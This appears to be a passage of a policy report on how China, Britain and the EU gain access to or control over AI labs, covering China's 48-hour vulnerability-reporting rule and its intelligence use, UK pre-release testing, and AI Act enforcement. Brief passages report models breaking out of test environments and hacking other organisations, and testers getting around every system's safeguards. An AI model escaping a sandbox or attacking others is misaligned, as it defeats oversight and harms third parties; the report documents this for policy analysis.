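The Cairo Review argues that Beijing steers its labs because seizing one would drive away talent and slow its work. The labs depend on elite engineers, commercial customers and contact with researchers elsewhere. A nationalised lab that lost its best staff or had to wait for officials' approval could fall behind even if the state gave it more chips. Beijing can instead influence a company through state contracts, access to computing power, technical standards and instructions from officials.

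DeepSeek's recent history supports the point about talent. It lost researchers to Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent while it was still independent, and CIW thinks it raised money mainly to keep the rest. Officials also seem to worry about speed. People familiar with the government's thinking told Mint in 2025 that officials feared too much regulation would leave China in second place.

The travel limits fit this argument less well. A government anxious to keep engineers happy would hesitate to restrict their families' holidays, and the limits may persuade ambitious people to leave earlier in their careers. The limits also reduce what the government would lose by seizing a company, because staff who cannot go abroad have fewer ways to escape a state employer, though they could still move to another Chinese company or put less effort into their work.

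A simpler explanation is that Beijing already gets most of what it wants without taking over labs. In that case, officials may act quickly if a lab refuses an important order. If they mainly fear losing talent, they should still hesitate to take it over. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing could impose harsher measures in response to defiance by an indispensable lab, a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, an American breakthrough or labs' use of computing power outside its control, but even then it would probably turn to stricter licensing and compulsory access before formal seizure.

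### The 48-hour rule for software flaws

A rule about software flaws gives the Chinese state its clearest legal right to early information. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is ready unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner.

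Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, traced how these reports can reach China's security services:

1. The company reports the flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The ministry has to share it with the police ministry and the national centre for responding to computer emergencies.
3. The emergency centre runs its own database and shares reports with partner organisations. These include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

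In an interview with The World (2024), Cary compared this to making every American company and researcher report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, then letting the CIA and the National Security Agency use its database.

A few days' notice of a flaw can be valuable to an intelligence agency. Cary and Del Rosso cite data from 2018 and 2019 showing that companies typically fixed a flaw about nine days after somebody reported it. If the ministry heard about the flaw on the second day, an agency could have up to a week to use it before a fix existed, and longer against the many users who install fixes late.

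There is strong evidence that the security services have access to the reports, but the evidence that they use them for hacking is less direct. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the Ministry of State Security, which ran an older database of flaws, had probably delayed publishing serious ones so that hackers could use them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state hackers were using a larger number of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft thought the new rule was a likely cause, but had less than a year of data.

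From 2018 to 2020, the emergency centre's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. In 2022 it published only ten. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about flaws, they should have released fixes, and the database should then have published the details. Cary and Del Rosso therefore suspect that the ministry was not telling manufacturers. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting its own flaws but getting nothing back. Researchers may also have reported fewer flaws, which would explain part of the fall.

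The Ministry of State Security also requires 151 partner companies to supply a total of at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Cary and Del Rosso calculated these figures from the membership requirements, not from actual reports. Leaked messages from the hacking contractor i-Soon suggest that a Chinese hacking contest also supplied flaws to the police ministry, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

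China's foreign ministry says the rule prevents leaks and explicitly supports reporting flaws to manufacturers, including foreign ones. The database could also help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a fix is available. But a government interested only in defence would not need to give an intelligence agency access before the manufacturer had fixed the flaw.

The rule will probably become more valuable to the state as AI gets better at finding flaws. A company that uses a model to search its own products may find hundreds of flaws and have to report them all within two days. The state would then benefit from the model's hacking capabilities without access to the model.

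### British testing by agreement

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. It is part of the government but is not a regulator, so it cannot demand a model or block a release. At a summit that November, leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet done so.

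Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute also publishes software that anyone can use to test models. In a December 2025 report on trends, it said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its testers have also found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, a newer model.

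If a company declines, the institute can test the model after its release, like any other customer, or download it without asking if it is open-weight. Testing at that stage is useful for research but too late to influence the release. The institute has tested both Chinese and American models. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of one of the institute's testing environments.

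Britain's access also depends on Washington. The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). In September the White House asked American companies to make the British testers wait. A British law requiring early access would have put the companies in a difficult position, but it could not have overridden American export controls.

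### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps it can take, starting with demands for documents and information. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model, and the Act lets it request access through an API or to the source code. It can then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

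A company that obstructs an evaluation or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual sales. For a company with sales of $47 billion, about Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, 3% would be $1.4 billion.

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside testing. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January.

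Those incidents show the limits of the Commission's early access. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, three months before the Commission asked for details. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models that companies are still testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) notes that developers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The companies may ask a court to decide how far that duty extends.

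The Commission inspects models to check whether companies obey market rules. An official might ask a model to write a computer virus to test its safeguards, but the Commission has no spy agency that could use the virus. By contrast, the National Security Agency can test a model under Executive Order 14409 and also has a use for its hacking capabilities. The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments that want a model for their armed forces have to buy one, build one or use an open-weight model.

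The Commission could still use the threat of a sales restriction to press for early access, as American officials have used informal pressure. There is no public evidence that it has done so. It would have less influence over a company willing to leave the European market.

### Whether stronger powers bring earlier access or seizure

China's legal powers have given the state earlier access to software flaws and public chatbots. Britain has no power to compel access, but it has tested leading American models before release. The European Commission usually has to wait until such models are on sale, because its powers generally begin when a product reaches the market. The usefulness of a legal power therefore depends on when it takes effect as well as how strong it is.

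None of the three governments is known to have seized a frontier lab. China has used its stronger powers mostly to keep staff, companies and technology in the country, which restricts private owners but doesn't take the labs from them. Still, the lack of reported seizures in China is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be in the United States. A Chinese lab ordered to hand over its weights might have to comply and say nothing, whereas an American lab could sue and tell the press.
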